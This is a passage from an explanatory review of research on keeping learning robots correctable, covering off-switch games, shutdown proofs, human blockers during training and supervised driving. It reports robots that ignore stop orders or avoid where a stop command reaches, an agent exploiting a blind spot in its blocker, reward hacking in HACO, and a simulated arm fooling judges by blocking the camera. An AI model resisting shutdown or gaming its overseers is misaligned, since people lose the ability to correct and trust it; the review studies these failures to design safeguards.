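The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when its owner has better judgment. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the owner overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions, especially if it had many to choose from.

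A robot may also ask and then ignore the answer. Suppose ε is 2% and the owner tells the confident robot to leave the papers alone. The robot is now 84% sure that the owner really objects. But an owner who objects loses only 5 on average if the papers are thrown out, while one who said no by mistake gains 45. The robot therefore expects to gain 2.8 by throwing them out anyway. Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the approach. Designers were supposed to rely on the off switch without having to specify the reward function perfectly, but now they have to specify the robot's initial beliefs correctly, which is probably just as hard.

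*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience is good, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own interests. A robot with a correct model of people can infer what they want, and on average it will do better than a robot that follows every order. But in simulations where the robot's model lacked features that people cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included unnecessary features, the robot erred towards obedience.

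Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on that estimate. If it often would have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this helped robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. The test is a useful precaution against the problem Bobu and colleagues describe, in which a robot can't represent the preference behind a push on its arm.

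### Errors in the robot's program

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot that can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, the programmers made a sign error in the reward function, so the robot counts the −50 as +54.

A faulty robot always chooses the risky job and ignores an instruction to stop, because it calculates that stopping gains nothing. In 5% of cases the person loses 50, which reduces the average outcome by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9 to the average, so the person can expect a loss whatever orders they give. More information about the person's wishes doesn't help, because the robot processes it with the same faulty function.

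If engineers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can order the safe job and stop any robot that starts the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the places where a stop command would reach it, it will, and the loss returns. Carey concludes that a stop command should depend on one small module that engineers can check, not on the whole learning system being correct.

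Even a correctly programmed robot may have a reason not to ask before acting if it has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that must delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one its code was written for. Old code on a new system does little harm, but new code on an old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the result is 1.75. Household robots will often be in a similar position, since they can feel the weight of a box or look behind a shelf. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the assistant ask less often.

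Implicit feedback may also weaken the case for waiting, because a robot that reads faces and watches its owner work can learn about the owner's wishes from more than the owner's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that this decision is the robot's only source of information about those wishes. They acknowledge that a robot with another source might prefer to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions under which the result weakens.

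### Putting the off switch first

One reply is to stop relying on uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot separate scores for waiting for a person's decision, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding changes that are hard to undo, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that the task can never outweigh the rest. Suppose waiting adds 100 points, failing to wait subtracts 100, and everything else can change the total by at most 50. The robot will then always wait, however unreliable it thinks the person is.

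Nayebi proves that a robot can meet this standard and still do harm, because waiting for a bad decision doesn't improve it. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the robot off whenever stopping is the better option, and that stopping is not harmful on average. Neither assumption is reliable for robots, because supervisors miss mistakes and stopping a car in the fast lane is dangerous. If the robot has to learn the scores from data, the bound on its chance of failure rises in proportion to the errors in the learned scores.

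Other theoretical results are less encouraging. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to do so.

All these results concern idealised agents that calculate the consequences of every option. The robots in the takeover studies don't reason about their off switches in this way, so the proofs are little help in predicting how those robots will behave. Carey's lesson is probably the most useful for designers, because programming errors are common and a simple stop mechanism is easier to check than a robot's beliefs.

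### Can a supervisor prevent accidents during training?

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this with agents that learned three Atari games. They chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

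The researchers used these decisions to train a *blocker*, a neural network that predicts which actions the person would veto. The blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed. They set it to block even slightly suspicious actions, because a needless veto does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

In Pong and Space Invaders, agents trained with oversight caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in many different ways, deaths fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames but didn't stop.

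An earlier blocker for Road Runner failed because of a few careless mistakes in the human labels used to train it. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. After 16 million frames, it learned by trial and error to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the blocker didn't classify as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

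#### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human effort with a simple formula:

time = seconds per judgement × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. The safer a robot is, the longer someone has to watch it to see its remaining mistakes. This is a serious problem for robots that start from a well-trained model, since they may make few dangerous moves during any practical period of supervision.

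The games also made the supervisor's job unusually easy, because the person could prevent every catastrophe with a single action at the last moment. A robot that stacks boxes badly may make its decisive mistake several minutes before the pile falls, so a last-moment action might not prevent the fall.

#### Supervised driving

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) covers a more realistic task, driving a simulated car through traffic. A person with a steering wheel and pedals took over whenever the car was about to get into danger. The method, HACO, trains the driving policy to prefer the person's actions to its own rejected ones and to need fewer takeovers, with no other reward.

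The table compares it with reinforcement learning that penalises collisions and with two methods that copy people's takeovers. One of these, Intervention Weighted Regression, gives takeovers extra weight. In the test drives, the cars drove unsupervised on roads not used in training.

| Method | Collisions in training | Steps of training data | Collisions per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
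| HACO | 30 | 30,000 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 50,000 | 2.38 | 4% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 77 | 50,000 | 3.39 | 64% |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |

The car trained with HACO, under human supervision, had about one-ninetieth as many collisions in training as the car trained by reinforcement learning without a supervisor. Much of this difference arose because the supervised car needed far less practice. Per 1,000 steps, it had about 1.0 collisions and the unsupervised car had 2.8. The unsupervised car probably crashed more often early in training, so this comparison may understate how much the supervisor helped. The supervisor kept their hands on the wheel and controlled the car for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps (28%), but did not prevent every collision, even in a session of only about 50 minutes.

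Li and colleagues also found two ways that supervision can teach a robot bad behaviour. When they removed the penalty for causing takeovers, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. In training, this made the person take over and steer well, which the method scored highly. In testing, nobody took over, and the car never completed a drive. When they gave a fixed penalty for every takeover, the car learned not to move. People often took over a moment late, when the car might already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty also fell on good actions.

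HACO avoids both problems by making the penalty depend on how much the car and the person disagree:

penalty = 1 − cosine of the angle between the car's action and the person's

Here an action is an arrow that combines steering with acceleration or braking. The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It applies only at the first step of each takeover. This worked well in the simulator, but the comparison with the fixed penalty is based on a single run.

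#### Physical robots

For physical robots, it is harder to measure how many accidents supervision prevents. Peng and colleagues trained their delivery robot and four-legged robot with about seven minutes (2,000 steps) of human supervision per task. Afterwards, in all 20 trials, the robot in the corridor stopped for a person who suddenly stepped in front of it, compared with 12 of 20 for behaviour cloning. It got past moving people in 18 of 20 trials and fixed obstacles in 17 of 20.

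These figures describe the finished policy. They don't show how often the robots hit something while learning, or how often they would have done so without a supervisor. Other recent studies of physical robots, including HIL-SERL and its successors, also concentrate on success rates and human effort. Researchers have a good reason not to train a robot unsupervised for comparison, since it would mean letting an untrained robot crash. They could still report near misses, contacts that exceed a force limit and emergency stops, which would show how much the supervisor protected the robot.

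Even UniIntervene++, which automates most of the rescuing, keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

### Does safe behaviour last?

A robot that was trained safely can still be unsafe on its own. In the driving experiments, HACO had far fewer collisions during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. Once training ended, cars trained by the two methods were about equally safe on their own, and both had between four and five times as many collisions per drive as a human.

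Saunders and colleagues tested more directly what happens when protection ends. In one version of Pong, a person first vetoed every forbidden move, then stopped, and the agent instead received a large penalty for each one it made. It avoided most forbidden moves, but the rate didn't appear to fall to zero.

They attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned about rare events while it trains on common ones. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 30%. While it was learning, it attempted such a move about once in 80 games. When the researchers stopped training the agent and had it always take its most probable action, it attempted no forbidden moves.

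A household robot that keeps adapting to its owner could lose safe habits in the same way. Freezing its policy would prevent this, but the robot would also stop learning what its owner likes. It may be better to let the robot keep learning while a separate, fixed blocker vetoes dangerous actions. In Pong, the same blocker prevented every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The failure in Road Runner shows that blocking is much harder when danger can take many forms.

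#### Situations no teacher saw

Robots can sometimes cope with events absent from their training. Peng and colleagues tested their four-legged robot with a person who turned sharply and walked away, which nobody had done during training. The robot kept following the person in all 20 trials, while a robot trained by behaviour cloning lost the person every time. During training, the supervisor had corrected the robot when it was close to losing sight of someone, which apparently taught it how to recover.

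In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained HACO in one simulated town and tested it in another. With human teaching, it had 12 collisions per drive, which is still unsafe but fewer than the 81 for a standard reinforcement learning method. Each method completed only 35% of its drives.

Small tests also can't rule out rare accidents. A robot that stops for a person in 20 out of 20 trials could still fail up to about 14% of the time. A delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day and has a serious accident on one trip in 3,000 would have about six serious accidents a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 3,000, testers would need around 9,000 trips without an accident. Nobody can run that many trials for every kitchen or corridor, so developers have to seek out dangerous situations, preferably in simulation or with dummies.

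### Supervisors who react too late

In Saunders and colleagues' study, supervisors needed 0.8 seconds on average to judge each observation, and they could slow the game down. The operator in the Sirius study took about two seconds to react to a physical arm. A robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres in that time. A supervisor can correct a robot that is slowly drifting towards a table, but not one that knocks over a glass before the supervisor can react.

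People also miss some failures, even when they have nothing to do except watch the robot, as in Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting study. If supervisors missed dangerous moves at the same rates as the study's participants missed failures, they would overlook between 3 and 11 out of every 100.

Laboratory sessions probably show supervisors at their best. Li and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, and participants then rested for at least three hours. An operator who monitors store robots through the night, or an owner who is also cooking dinner, has to stay alert for longer with less to hold their attention. As the robot improves, the supervisor also has less to do and may be tempted to look away just when the remaining mistakes are hardest to predict.

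### Behaviour that only looks right

Human judges can reward only what they see. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017, when they trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot was meant to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. The judges, answering honestly, rewarded this because it looked like a grasp.

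Later work suggests that this wasn't specific to one simulation. Garber and colleagues cite 2024 research showing that when people see only part of what an AI system does, training on their feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. They also cite a theoretical analysis in which an assistant gains by interfering with what the person can observe.

Automatic judges have the same weakness. The agent in Road Runner exploited a gap in its blocker, and a robot arm that gets its reward from a camera-based success detector could learn to fool the detector. A second camera or a force sensor in the gripper would make this harder, as would a later check, such as whether the dishes in the cupboard are intact. But someone has to think of these checks, and people tend to discover what they should have measured after the robot has exploited the omission.

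### Teachers who disagree

Most of the methods described so far assume that all the feedback comes from one person, or from people who want the same thing, but family members often want different things. Suppose one parent doesn't mind if the robot passes close to a toddler and the other does. The first parent is at home more and answers seven of the robot's ten questions. If the robot uses the choice formula with β = 1 and a gap of 1 between the options, and treats the answers as coming from one person, it will calculate a 98% probability that passing close is fine, just because the first parent answered more questions.

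Averaging people's feedback can be worse. If one person steers a robot to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, a policy that copies the average hits the obstacle. The robot could avoid both mistakes by identifying its teachers and keeping a separate estimate for each, but it would then need a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Taking turns may be good enough for matters of comfort and taste, but when there is physical risk, it seems better to follow the more cautious person, even if this makes the robot less useful to everyone else.

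Some people should also have more authority over a robot than others. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take control in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. An emergency stop, however, should work for anybody, including a child, as long as stopping is safe.

### People who fake reactions

If a robot learns from faces, anyone it can see can influence it. None of the facial-reaction studies described earlier tested people who were trying to mislead the robot, but the choice formula shows how easily they could. In the coffee example, one deliberate answer multiplied the odds by 2.72 and one frown by 1.65. Two fake frowns would therefore cancel an honest answer, and three would outweigh it. Ten fake frowns, which one person could produce in a minute, would multiply the odds by about 148.

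Pretending to approve can also teach a robot bad behavior. If friends find it funny when the robot bumps into furniture and applaud each time, the robot may learn to do it again, even if they don't intend to teach it anything.

Designers can limit the damage by counting a run of similar reactions as one signal, having the robot learn only from people it knows, and capping how much implicit feedback can change its estimates. For anything risky, the robot could treat a reaction only as a reason to ask a question. After a smile, it might ask whether to take a shorter route with the coffee next time, but a smile shouldn't be able to make it move faster near people.

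### Recording people in order to learn from them

Informed consent is difficult for implicit feedback, because people may behave differently, or put on reactions, if they know a robot is learning from them. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, participants consented to take part without knowing how the researchers would use their reactions, and the researchers debriefed them at the end.

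That arrangement doesn't work in a home. The recording never ends, so there is no natural moment for a debriefing, and visitors and children may not know that the robot is learning from their faces. Unlike an EEG headset, a camera doesn't make it obvious that something is recording, and a household robot needs cameras anyway to find its way around.

Privacy can conflict with accuracy. Cui and colleagues expect the software to interpret reactions better if it trains on the individual user, and they suggest that this could protect groups that the original data represented poorly. But the robot then has to collect more intimate data from those same people. The problem is worst with brain recordings, because error-related responses are involuntary and the wearer can't choose to keep a particular reaction private.

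Manufacturers could reduce the risk by processing video inside the robot, deleting it once the software has estimated a reward from it, and letting owners switch off learning from faces without switching off navigation. The robot could also indicate when it is learning from someone. Some people would then start acting for it, which would make their reactions less useful as implicit feedback, but that loss seems acceptable for a robot in someone's living room.

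### Safeguards that don't depend on learning

Some protections work no matter how badly the robot has misunderstood its teachers. An emergency stop can cut power to the motors through its own circuit, and a separate controller that the learned policy can't change can limit speed and force. These devices follow Carey's advice to rely on something small enough to check, and a robot can't unlearn them. A learned blocker is different because it can fail in situations missing from its training data.

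Speed limits also give a human supervisor more time to react. During a two-second reaction, a robot travels half a metre at a quarter of a metre per second, compared with two metres at one metre per second. If it hits someone at the slower speed, its moving parts carry one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy.

A robot has to stop when someone presses its stop button, even if it is sure the press was a mistake. It may then use the press as evidence about what the owner wants. Designers should also be careful about penalizing the robot for each press. HACO's car learned to stand still when every takeover carried a fixed penalty, and a more capable robot might learn to work where nobody can reach the button.

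Engineers still have to decide what each robot should do when told to stop. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the stop button, and an arm that lets go may drop a pan of hot oil. A robot can also cause harm while staying within every speed and force limit, for example by handing someone the wrong medicine.
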